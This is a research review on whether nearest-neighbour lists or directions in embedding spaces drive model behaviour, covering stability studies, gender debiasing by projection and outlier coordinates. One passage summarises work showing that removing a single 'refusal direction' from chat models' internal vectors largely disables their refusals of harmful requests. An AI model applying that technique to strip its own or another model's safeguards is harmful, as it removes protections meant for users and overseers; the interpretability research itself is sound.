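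Different neighbour graphs can also be sufficient for the same task. The original and stretched versions of a space have different neighbour graphs, but with enough links, each graph could be used to rebuild the version it came from. Linear regression would then make the same predictions from either version.

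## Correlations between neighbour overlap and model behaviour

Researchers can also test statistically whether neighbour lists matter to downstream models. They train many pairs of embedding spaces, measure how much the two spaces in each pair differ, train a downstream model on each space and count how often the two models disagree. If neighbour lists matter, the models should disagree more often when their spaces' neighbour lists differ more. Leszczynski and colleagues ran this comparison in 2020 with neighbour overlap and four other measures.

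### Wikipedia a year apart

The research was motivated by a problem companies face when they retrain their models on fresh data: predictions change for no good reason. In one sentiment task, adding 1 per cent more text to the embeddings' training data changed 15 per cent of the predictions.

In each pair, one space came from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia and the other from a 2018 copy, each about 4.5 billion words long. Leszczynski and colleagues used three training algorithms: GloVe, CBOW (a variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its context) and matrix completion, which fits the inner products of word vectors to a table of co-occurrence scores. They varied the number of coordinates from 25 to 800 and the precision from 32 bits per coordinate down to one. To store a coordinate in b bits, they rounded it to one of 2^b equally spaced values. They tested 36 combinations of dimension and precision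 for each algorithm, each with three random seeds.

The downstream tasks were named entity recognition and sentence classification, the latter on four datasets for sentiment analysis and similar tasks. The sentence classifier applies a linear model to the average of a sentence's word vectors. The entity tagger is a bidirectional LSTM. Both kept the word vectors fixed during training. Disagreement is the share of test items on which the two models of a pair give different answers. For the tagger, it is measured only on words that are part of a name.

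### Five measures of difference

X and X̃ are the tables of word vectors in the two spaces, each with n words and d coordinates. U and Ũ are their left singular vectors, which determine the predictions of a linear regression. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, and tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The last column gives each measure's value for the earlier example of the words p, q and r, where stretching the second axis by a factor of 3 changed p's nearest neighbour but not the predictions of linear regression.

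| Measure | Formula | Value for the stretched example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | Average over words of (neighbours on both lists) / k | 0.67 (k = 1) |
| Semantic displacement | Average over words of 1 − cos(xᵢ, Rx̃ᵢ), where R is the rotation or reflection that best aligns the spaces | 0.01 |
| Pairwise inner product (PIP) loss | ‖XXᵀ − X̃X̃ᵀ‖ | 16.7 |
| Eigenspace overlap | ‖UᵀŨ‖² / d | 1 |
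| Eigenspace instability | tr[(UUᵀ + ŨŨᵀ − 2ŨŨᵀUUᵀ)Σ] / tr(Σ) | 0 |

The two eigenspace measures score the original and stretched spaces as identical, although neighbour overlap shows that one word in three has a new nearest neighbour. The PIP loss has no fixed scale, so doubling the length of every vector in both spaces quadruples it but leaves every cosine unchanged.

Leszczynski and colleagues derived eigenspace instability from linear regression. Two regressions trained on the same targets y, one on each embedding, predict UUᵀy and ŨŨᵀy. If y is random with mean zero and covariance Σ, the eigenspace instability equals the expected squared difference between these predictions divided by the expected squared size of y.

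The matrix Σ specifies which patterns of targets are likely. If all patterns are equally likely, the measure reduces to (2d/n)(1 − eigenspace overlap), so for a fixed number of coordinates it ranks pairs just as eigenspace overlap does. Leszczynski and colleagues instead built Σ from the 800-coordinate vectors and weighted each direction in proportion to the cube of its spread λ, so a direction with ten times the spread counts a thousand times as much.

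### Which measure predicted disagreement

They judged the measures by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the pairs by a measure gives the same order as ranking them by disagreement, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the two overlaps, they used one minus the score. They also tested whether the measures could be used to choose settings without training any downstream model. The easier test was to pick the more stable of two combinations of dimension and precision, and the harder one was to pick the most stable of all combinations that take up the same memory. The ranges below cover three algorithms and three tasks: sentiment, subjectivity and named entities.

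| Measure | Rank correlation with disagreement | Wrong choices between two settings | Excess disagreement over the best choice at fixed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.74 to 0.92 | 11 to 23% | 0.23 to 1.07 points |
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 to 0.84 | 15 to 24% | 0.28 to 1.42 points |
| Semantic displacement | 0.16 to 0.70 | 24 to 47% | 0.27 to 3.73 points |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.01 to 0.63 | 28 to 52% | 0.20 to 3.60 points |
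| PIP loss | −0.40 to 0.56 | 28 to 64% | 0.74 to 3.63 points |

Neighbour overlap had the highest correlation in six of the nine combinations of task and algorithm, and eigenspace instability in the other three. On two further sentiment datasets, neighbour overlap had correlations from 0.74 to 0.94.

The PIP loss did worst, although it compares the full Gram matrices, which contain everything that plain gradient descent can use under Wadia and colleagues' assumptions. Their theorem concerns identical matrices, and it does not imply that predictions change in proportion to the sum of squared changes in the matrix. Some small changes affect a downstream model much more than a large change such as a uniform rescaling, which barely matters.

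The gap between the two eigenspace measures suggests why neighbour overlap predicted disagreement so well. Eigenspace overlap counts every direction equally, including those with little spread, which may be mostly noise that differs between training runs. Eigenspace instability gives the most weight to the directions with the most spread. Those directions also contribute most to the distances between words, so neighbour lists depend mainly on them too. Neighbour overlap may therefore predict disagreement because it is a good indicator of whether those directions have changed.

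The sentence classifier computes only how far a sentence's average vector lies along one learned direction, and it never uses neighbours. Neighbour overlap still predicted its disagreements, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 on the two tasks in the table, so such a correlation is no evidence that a model uses neighbours.

### Memory, tuning and accuracy

Memory size affects both neighbour overlap and model agreement. Up to about 1,000 bits per word, each doubling of memory lowered disagreement by 1.3 percentage points on average. Coarse rounding also changes neighbour lists, so overlap and agreement would rise together with memory even if neither affected the other. The same effect could have strengthened the correlations for the other three measures, and it mostly did not, but the fixed-memory test is a better check. In that test, neighbour overlap beat both always choosing the highest precision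 and always choosing the lowest in all nine cases, so it contains information beyond memory size. It beat the other measures much less consistently. It was best in only four of the nine cases, and with CBOW vectors at least one of the simpler measures beat it on every task.

Leszczynski and colleagues also chose the number of neighbours, k, by its average correlation with disagreement on validation data from the same five datasets. This probably inflated the results very little, because the average correlation was 0.766 for k = 1, 0.785 for the chosen k = 5 and 0.763 for k = 100. They tuned k only on CBOW and matrix completion, and the chosen value worked just as well for the GloVe vectors they added later.

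The same figures cast doubt on the claim that close neighbours are special. The lists covered only the 10,000 most frequent words, so a list of 1,000 contained a tenth of the vocabulary, yet its average correlation was still 0.675. Short lists predicted disagreement somewhat better than long ones, but long lists, which cover broad regions of the space, also predicted much of it.

Some disagreement between models does not come from the embeddings. With 400-coordinate CBOW vectors held fixed, changing the order of the training examples altered 9.0 per cent of the sentiment predictions, while replacing the 2017 vectors with the 2018 ones altered 6.6 per cent. Two models can therefore share every neighbour list and still disagree often. In the main experiment, Leszczynski and colleagues excluded this effect by giving both models in a pair the same seeds. They also rotated the 2018 space to match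 the 2017 one before rounding, because early trials suggested that this reduced disagreement. Rotation leaves neighbour lists unchanged but affects how each coordinate is rounded.

Disagreement is also different from accuracy. Two sentiment models that are each right 90 per cent of the time may agree on every sentence or disagree on up to 20 per cent. In the 2020 experiment, less stable entity taggers were also clearly less accurate, but many of the sentiment tasks showed no strong relationship between stability and accuracy. Precision affected stability slightly more than dimension did, while dimension affected accuracy much more. A measure that predicts whether two models will agree may therefore be a poor guide to which embedding is better.

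### Compressed vectors and task scores

*On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, by Avner May and three colleagues, had addressed accuracy directly a year earlier. The paper introduced eigenspace overlap as a way to tell how well a compressed embedding will perform. For linear regression, the reasoning is exact. Suppose that compression keeps all d coordinates, and that the true targets are random patterns that a linear model on the original vectors can fit. The expected rise in mean squared error is then

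(d/n)(1 − eigenspace overlap)

so an overlap of 1 means no loss at all.

May and colleagues compressed GloVe vectors, FastText vectors and the input embeddings of BERT, a 2018 language model. They used four methods: rounding, clustering the coordinate values, reducing the number of coordinates, and a learned code. They then trained models on the compressed vectors for question answering, sentiment analysis and other language tasks, and compared the models' scores with four measures of compression quality.

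| Measure | Rank correlation with task score (absolute value) | Wrong choices between two compressed embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.73 to 0.93 | 10 to 20% |
| Δmax | 0.51 to 0.86 | 15 to 30% |
| Δ | 0.29 to 0.46 | 32 to 58% |
| PIP loss | 0.25 to 0.49 | 31 to 40% |

Δ and Δmax bound how far compression stretches or shrinks the Gram matrix in any direction. They describe the worst case, and some embeddings with bad values still performed well. The ranges come from the largest datasets. On seven sentence classification datasets, the correlation for eigenspace overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.83, and for GloVe it was lower than the correlation for Δmax on two of them.

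None of the four measures uses neighbours, so the comparison cannot show whether neighbour overlap would have predicted the scores better. It does show that the exact coordinates matter little. Rounding every GloVe coordinate to one of two values lowered F1 in question answering by 0.47 points. By the PIP loss, these rounded vectors were over 1.3 times as far from the originals as vectors reduced to a sixth as many coordinates, yet they scored more than 2.5 points higher.

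Eigenspace overlap predicted behaviour well here but poorly in the 2020 study, where its correlations over all five tasks ranged from −0.07 to 0.68. May and colleagues compared each compressed space with its own original, so the original model could have used any direction that was lost. Leszczynski and colleagues compared spaces trained on different text, whose minor directions would differ anyway. How well a measure predicts behaviour therefore depends on how the spaces came to differ, and the strong result for neighbour overlap may not hold for other kinds of difference.

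### Intrinsic tests as predictors

An older line of research asks whether intrinsic tests, which score the similarities in a single embedding space, predict how well downstream models will do. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues called the reliance on human similarity ratings unsustainable in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016). At the same workshop, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo tested whether scores based on such ratings predict downstream performance, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (2016). They trained skip-gram vectors with nine context windows, from one word on each side to 30, and used them in three tagging tasks, including chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases.

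| Test | Window of 1 | Window of 5 | Window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 (correlation with ratings) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SimLex-999 (correlation with ratings) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| Chunking (F1) | 91.4 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Named entities (F1) | 85.2 | 84.8 | 83.7 |

Vectors trained with wide context windows score better on WordSim-353, but narrow windows suit the taggers better. Scores on six of the eight rating sets in the results correlated negatively with performance on all three tasks, so choosing vectors by any of those six would have been worse than choosing at random. Only SimLex-999 predicted task performance well, with correlations of 0.85 to 1.00.

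Chiu and colleagues explain this by the kind of similarity that scores highly in each rating set. Wide windows place words on the same topic close together, like *rain* and *storm*, and most rating sets give such pairs high scores. Narrow windows group words with the same function in a sentence, which is what tagging requires. SimLex-999 gives high scores only to words that mean nearly the same thing. The explanation is plausible, but the near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the nine sets of vectors differ only in window size. Any score that falls steadily as the window widens will correlate with tagging at close to 1, whatever the reason for its fall.

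In results that Artetxe and colleagues published in 2018, word2vec scored higher than GloVe on SimLex-999, at 44.2 against 40.7, and their cosine-based system for comparing sentences also did slightly better with word2vec. But the neural network they trained for the same task did better with GloVe, at 74.9 against 72.7. Word2vec, GloVe and FastText rank in the same order on MEN, one of the rating sets that had failed Chiu and colleagues' test, as they do with the trained network, though three embeddings could easily fall into the same order by chance. Still, the reversal between word2vec and GloVe is consistent with the point that a trained model can reweight the directions of its input, while a cosine test cannot.

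### The kind of neighbours

In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of 908 words in each of 60 embeddings, made with three algorithms, four types of context and five vector sizes. They used dictionaries and word counts to measure 21 properties of these lists, such as how many neighbours are synonyms of the word, share its part of speech or are rare. They then correlated these properties with the embeddings' scores on eight downstream tasks, mostly using the 100 nearest neighbours.

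Embeddings whose neighbour lists contained many synonyms and other dictionary relations tended to do well on sentiment, inference and relation classification. Those whose neighbours shared a word's grammatical form or part of speech tended to do well on the three tagging tasks. Standard intrinsic tests correlated with the first group of tasks and hardly at all with tagging. This agrees with Chiu and colleagues' negative result but limits it to tagging. If neighbours matter, the most useful ones depend on the task, so no single neighbour list would suit every task.

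A comparison of GloVe and skip-gram weakens the case that neighbours cause differences in downstream performance. With 500 coordinates and ordinary context windows, GloVe scored higher than skip-gram for neighbours that share a part of speech, 35.5 against 31.7. But a part-of-speech tagger using GloVe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, against 87.9 per cent with skip-gram. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the information in neighbours is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

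The GloVe vectors also had far fewer rare words among their neighbours than the skip-gram and CBOW vectors, and they scored worse on all three tagging tasks. A third of the 60 embeddings were GloVe vectors, so any property that distinguishes GloVe from word2vec could correlate with tagging scores across the whole collection, even if that property has no effect on taggers. Computing the correlations within each algorithm would be a fairer test.

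*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) presents an intrinsic test that correlates word vectors with features from dictionaries and annotated text. Its scores correlated with downstream results more consistently than similarity ratings did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, compared six embedding models and found that some intrinsic tests correlate with performance on language tasks better than others. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reports that many common intrinsic tests may not predict task scores, though later studies support a few.

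### Tests on newer models

In a modern language model, the vectors of interest usually come from inside the network, and no separate downstream model receives them. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design to this case in a benchmark of 24 measures of similarity between networks. Two of its six tests use ten trained copies of a network that differ only in their random seeds. For each of the 45 pairs, they compare the similarity of the final hidden layers with the differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. The language models are BERT, the smaller ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

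ReSi includes versions of four of the five measures from the 2020 study, all except eigenspace instability. Its version of neighbour overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten that share seven items have an overlap of 0.70 and a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54.

In ReSi, each network learns its hidden layer and its classifier together, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in predictions may therefore come from either part. Leszczynski and colleagues avoided this weakness in their 2020 experiment by fixing the embeddings before training the downstream models, so differences between embeddings could cause disagreement but not result from it. Klabunde and colleagues offer ReSi as a guide to choosing a measure for a given purpose, and *From Layers to Networks* (2026) has since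 used the same two tests to assess a new measure.

Two more recent comparisons favour measures of relative position, though not neighbour lists in particular. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compares how well different measures separate families of models. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the tables of distances between all pairs of inputs, separated the families most clearly, with a clustering score of 0.56. Methods that first fit a map from one space to the other scored 0.13 to 0.29. But a model's family reflects its design and training, and two models from one family may behave quite differently.

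*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between how similar two language models' internal representations are and how the models behave when they interact. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares whole Gram matrices after moving each space's average to the origin. Distant pairs of inputs affect the score as well as close ones, so the trends could arise without nearest neighbours playing a special role.

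## Experiments that remove or isolate single directions

Removing one direction from an embedding space while barely changing the neighbour lists can separate the information in nearest neighbours from the information that downstream models use, which correlations cannot do. Researchers ran many of these experiments for a different purpose, to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors.

### Hard debiasing

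In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and his colleagues found that word2vec vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*. They looked for a gender direction g, roughly the line from *he* to *she*, by computing the main direction of the differences within ten such pairs. A word's bias was its position along that line. Their remedy, hard debiasing, takes every word that is not gendered by definition and subtracts its component along g:

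w ← w − (w·g)g

Here *g* has length 1. Words like *mother* and *queen* keep their component along *g*. A second step makes every neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as *man* and *woman*.

The subtraction changes the inner product of two neutral words w and v to

w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

so the change is the product of two numbers that are usually small. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have length 1, a cosine of 0.60, and components of 0.2 and 0.25 along g. The inner product falls by 0.05, and after correction for the shorter vectors the cosine is 0.58. Both words have lost their whole gender component and are still about as close as before.

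Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of the gender pattern survives. They removed the words that are gendered by definition, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased of the rest, and had a standard algorithm sort these 1,000 words into two clusters. Before debiasing, the clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and afterwards with 92.5 per cent. (Chance is 50 per cent.)

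They also counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased. This count correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after. In a third test, they trained a classifier that can learn curved boundaries on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25 per cent with the original vectors and 88.88 per cent with the debiased ones.

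Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on a method that trains GloVe to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of every vector, which users can then drop. With that coordinate dropped, a classifier recovered the pattern with 96.53 per cent accuracy, higher than in the earlier tests. Even a coordinate trained to represent a concept may therefore not contain all the information about it.

Some of the surviving pattern is harmless. The most female-biased words included *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, which the lists of gendered words had missed and which are related in meaning regardless of stereotypes. The correlation for professions is better evidence of surviving stereotypes, but it weakened. The share of variation that the original bias accounts for (the squared correlation) fell from 56 to 37 per cent.

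### How the pattern survives

The gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not contain all of it. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction and the second reflects whether a word occurs in texts about caring for people. *Nurse* is at (−0.3, 0.9), *nanny* at (−0.4, 0.8), *captain* at (0.3, −0.9) and *sergeant* at (0.4, −0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves *nurse* beside *nanny* and *captain* beside *sergeant*.

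In this example, the two groups keep their neighbourhoods because a second direction remains and still separates them perfectly. The surviving neighbourhoods are therefore not evidence that the information is in neighbourhoods rather than directions. The 2019 results rule out the idea that one chosen direction contains all the gender information, but a few dozen directions together could still contain it.

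In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed directions until none remained that a linear classifier could use to predict gender. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it has learned, and repeats the process on what remains. After ten rounds, a new linear classifier predicted gender correctly 54.4 per cent of the time. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as *woman* − *man* and *mary* − *john*, left accuracy at 80.7 per cent.

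After 35 rounds, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, and the two clusters had vanished. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and the correlation between professions' neighbours and their original bias had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Information can be present in neighbourhoods without being present in any single direction. If male words filled the white squares of a chessboard and female words the black ones, no straight line across the board would separate them much better than chance. But most words would share a square with their nearest neighbours, and a network that can learn nonlinear boundaries could learn the squares.

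It is less clear how much of the 0.734 correlation reflects gender. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the measure labels neighbours by their *original* bias. *Chemist* should be near other scientific words, and if those words originally leaned male, *chemist* still counts as male-biased. Only a method that also moved scientific words away from each other would bring the correlation to zero.

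### One projection and almost the same neighbours

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same linear result with one projection, which they called Mean Projection. They took the average vector of the male words, μ₁, and of the female words, μ₂, and removed the direction μ₁ − μ₂. The two averages then coincide, which leaves very little information that a linear classifier can use to tell the two groups apart.

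| Method | Directions removed | Linear classifier afterwards | Non-linear classifier afterwards | Neighbours' correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 1 | – | 88.9% | 0.747 to 0.606 |
| INLP | 35 rounds | 49.3% | 85.0% | 0.852 to 0.734 |
| Mean Projection | 1 | 50.6% | 81.6% | 0.852 to 0.745 |
| D4 | 6 | 59.1% | 59.1% | – |

The first and last rows use word2vec vectors and the middle two use GloVe, so only the middle rows are directly comparable. Those two rows suggest that the other 34 rounds of INLP removed hardly any more gender information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues confirmed this by following Mean Projection with 34 projections along random directions. INLP had raised the vectors' agreement with the human ratings in SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489, and the random projections raised it to 0.478 on average.

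They also counted changes among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours and Mean Projection changed 8. Neighbour overlap for these words was thus 93 per cent, although a linear classifier had gone from perfect accuracy at telling male from female words to guessing. For that classifier the direction mattered and the neighbour lists were a poor guide. (The lists of 22 given names changed more, by 24 neighbours out of 66, as one would expect of words with a large gender component.)

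This is the clearest evidence so far against the strong form of the 2017 hypothesis, because it shows that the simplest kind of downstream model can learn completely different things from two spaces with almost the same neighbour lists.

The last row of the table comes from *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (Davis, Jackson and Lizotte, 2020), whose method, D4, works much like INLP. Removing six directions cut clustering accuracy from 99.8 to 74.3 per cent, and the kind of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than a linear one. The classifier's failure does not show that the gender information is gone, because the same kind of classifier also fell to chance on INLP's vectors, from which a neural network recovered gender 85 per cent of the time.

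Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, suggest that the remaining clusters are due to first names, because professions that occur near the same names end up close to one another even if they never occur near *he* or *she*. The idea is plausible, but their test is weak. They trained on a small corpus in which professions clustered by gender with only 58 per cent accuracy even before they masked the names, and masking did not change that figure.

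### Removal methods since 2023

Newer methods try to remove the non-linear information that linear methods leave behind. *Shielded Representations* (2023) introduced one that uses the gradients of neural classifiers instead of the weights of linear ones. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of male words match that of female words, not just the averages. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more information. They argue that an orthogonal projection preserves local structure, but this holds only approximately. Such a projection shortens some distances more than others, so it can reorder neighbours if it removes many dimensions.

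Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use nearest neighbours to decide which directions to edit. Their method treats every vector separately:

1. Find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and compute the directions along which these neighbours are most spread out.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at this vector.
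3. Keep only the part of that direction that lies within the directions from step 1.
4. Move the vector a short way, limited by its average distance to its neighbours, and repeat.

MANCE was tested on internal vectors from 13 language models, with gender, sycophancy and safety as the concepts to remove. After INLP alone, a fresh neural network still predicted the concept 15.2 points better than always guessing the more common answer. After INLP and MANCE together, the margin was 1.8 points, with at most one point of damage to a second property that the edit was meant to preserve. When three points of damage were allowed, the best variant brought the average margin to zero in 37 of 39 settings.

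A version that moved vectors in any direction left 6 to 10 points. Avitan and colleagues take this as evidence that edits should stay among natural vectors. However, that version also dropped the limit on step size from step 4, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat neighbours and directions as alternatives, because the neighbours of any one point show which directions the model's vectors vary in near it.

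### Does the remaining pattern reach applications?

These tests show only that gender information is present. Gonen and Goldberg feared that a program for screening CVs would use it, but they did not build one.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias in embeddings with bias in finished systems. For the embeddings they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which scores a word t by

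average cos(t, a) over male words a − average cos(t, b) over female words b

and compares the scores of two groups of words, such as career and family terms. For the systems they measured differences in performance. One system worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and its bias was the gap between sentences that fit a stereotype about jobs and sentences that contradict it. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

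Researchers made many versions of each embedding, some less biased and some more, and trained downstream systems on them while keeping the vectors fixed. They found no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems that held across tasks, languages and embedding methods. The pronoun task came closest to showing one, with a moderate correlation for word2vec but none for fastText.

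Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately avoided methods that project out a gender direction. They expected these methods to improve WEAT without changing the systems' behaviour, because the neighbour clusters stay in place, but they ran no experiment to check. Their study therefore does not test the leftover pattern, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

The missing correlation in the pronoun task also had a simpler cause. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the earlier word lists concerned school subjects and family life, while the task concerned occupations. They repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and word lists taken from the tasks themselves.

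| Rank correlation of WEAT with | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the pronoun task | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Bias in hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The high correlations in the first row come close to evidence from an intervention, because Katô and Miyao had changed the embeddings by moving those same occupations towards or away from gendered words. This changed the similarity between words such as *secretary* and *she*, which need not be on each other's neighbour lists. The pronoun system evidently responds to similarities beyond the nearest few words.

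In their scatter plots, the pronoun system still scored about 0.1 higher in F1 on stereotypical sentences when the WEAT score was zero. This gap could come from neighbourhoods that kept their gender pattern or from stereotypes in the system's own training texts, which changing the embeddings does not affect.

Results for language models depend just as much on the choice of test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares five models and reports that some embedding measures correlate strongly with bias in a system that classifies biographies, while others correlate less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the model's internals and its behaviour were measured on different datasets.

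In the biographies task, a classifier reads a short biography and chooses among 28 professions. Its bias is the gap between how often it correctly identifies men's and women's professions. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's vectors for almost 400,000 biographies and retrained the final linear classifier. The average gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. In the later comparison, Mean Projection with one direction per profession cut the gap by 52 per cent, while up to 300 rounds of INLP cut it by 64 per cent.

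So a modest number of directions accounts for about half of the bias in this system. The other half may not be due to neighbours, since men and women in the same profession may write about different work.

### Directions that a trained model uses

Retraining a classifier after removing a direction tests whether the remaining information is enough for the task. Testing whether a finished model uses that direction requires editing the vectors inside the model. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) draws this distinction for image classifiers, whose decisions may still rely on a concept even after successful linear removal of that concept.

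In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's internal vectors, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. How easily a classifier could recover a property did not predict how much its removal hurt performance, so finding a property in the vectors does not show that the model uses it.

The best-known positive case is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, as Mean Projection does. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

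The second half of that experiment adds the same vector to every internal vector at one layer. This does not change any straight-line distance between them, so every harmless request keeps its nearest neighbours among the other harmless requests, yet the model's behaviour reverses. The shifted vectors do move closer to those of unshifted harmful requests, but the finished model has no access to that collection of vectors. It has only its weights, and their effect depends on where the shifted vector lies.

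### Arbitrary axes and meaningful directions

Even if the axes of an embedding space are arbitrary, so that coordinate 17 means nothing in particular, other directions in the space may still have meaning. Writers on embeddings often confuse the claim that the axes are arbitrary with the stronger claim that no direction means anything, which would leave only the relations between points to interpret.

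Let w be a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words, and R a rotation. Rotating the space turns a word x into Rx and the direction into Rw, and

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

Every word keeps its position along the direction, and only the coordinates that describe the direction have changed. The Gram matrix also preserves all such directions, although it omits the axes. Random starting vectors are therefore a good reason not to interpret single coordinates, but they don't undermine the search for directions.

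The first claim is nearly exact for plain gradient descent, but it also has exceptions. Many networks apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each coordinate separately, so the computation at that layer depends on the axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the original point by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so its length is still about 1.41.

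### Outlier coordinates

In the vectors that transformers pass between layers, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest, although one would expect the axes to be arbitrary because no such function applies directly to these vectors.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, defined an outlier as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned several language models on classification tasks and found that the outliers from pre-training persisted. They then classified inputs for each task using a single outlier coordinate, choosing one answer above a threshold and the other below it. In some models this was almost as accurate as using the full vector.

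The claim that single coordinates carry no usable information is false for these models, but this result is weaker evidence against the claim that nearest neighbours carry such information. Training on a task with two answers pushes the two groups of inputs apart. If they separate along one high-variance coordinate, an input's nearest neighbours will mostly share its answer too.

A single coordinate with very large values can also distort neighbour lists. Suppose two 768-coordinate vectors both have the value 30 in one coordinate, while their other 767 coordinates are unrelated and have an average square of 1. Their cosine is about 900/(900 + 767), or 0.54, nearly all of it from that one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominate cosine similarity in transformers, and that these are not the coordinates that matter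 most to the model's behaviour. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance largely corrected the problem.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Dimensions Favor Frequent Tokens in Language Models*, found that outlier dimensions in the last layer push the model towards predicting common words. The remaining dimensions counteract this where a common word would be wrong. An outlier dimension can thus be useful to the model and still carry little information about the meaning of a particular input.

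### Why these axes are special

The likely cause is the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's step separately and so singles out the coordinate axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam.

Later experiments changed the optimiser. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients before Adam processed them and made a small change to the attention mechanism. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and rises with extreme values, fell from 1,657 to 3.1. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They used Muon, an optimiser that does not scale weights individually, and made two changes to the architecture.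 The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in a standard model.

A trained model also works without its outlier axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the vectors that pass between a language model's layers and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. This removed the outliers without changing the function the model computed. The outlier coordinates are therefore real, but they result from how people train transformers, and the information in them survives as a direction when the axes change.

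### Readable directions

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) used independent component analysis to look for axes with recognisable meanings, which the given axes usually lack. The method whitens the embeddings, then rotates them until the values along each axis are as far as possible from a normal distribution. This tends to produce axes where a few words score very high and most score near zero. Many of the resulting axes had a recognisable theme, and similar ones appeared in different languages. The rotation makes the coordinates readable without changing any neighbour list.

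A rotation can supply only as many perpendicular axes as the space has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders drop this limit. They represent a vector x by a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input:

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + c

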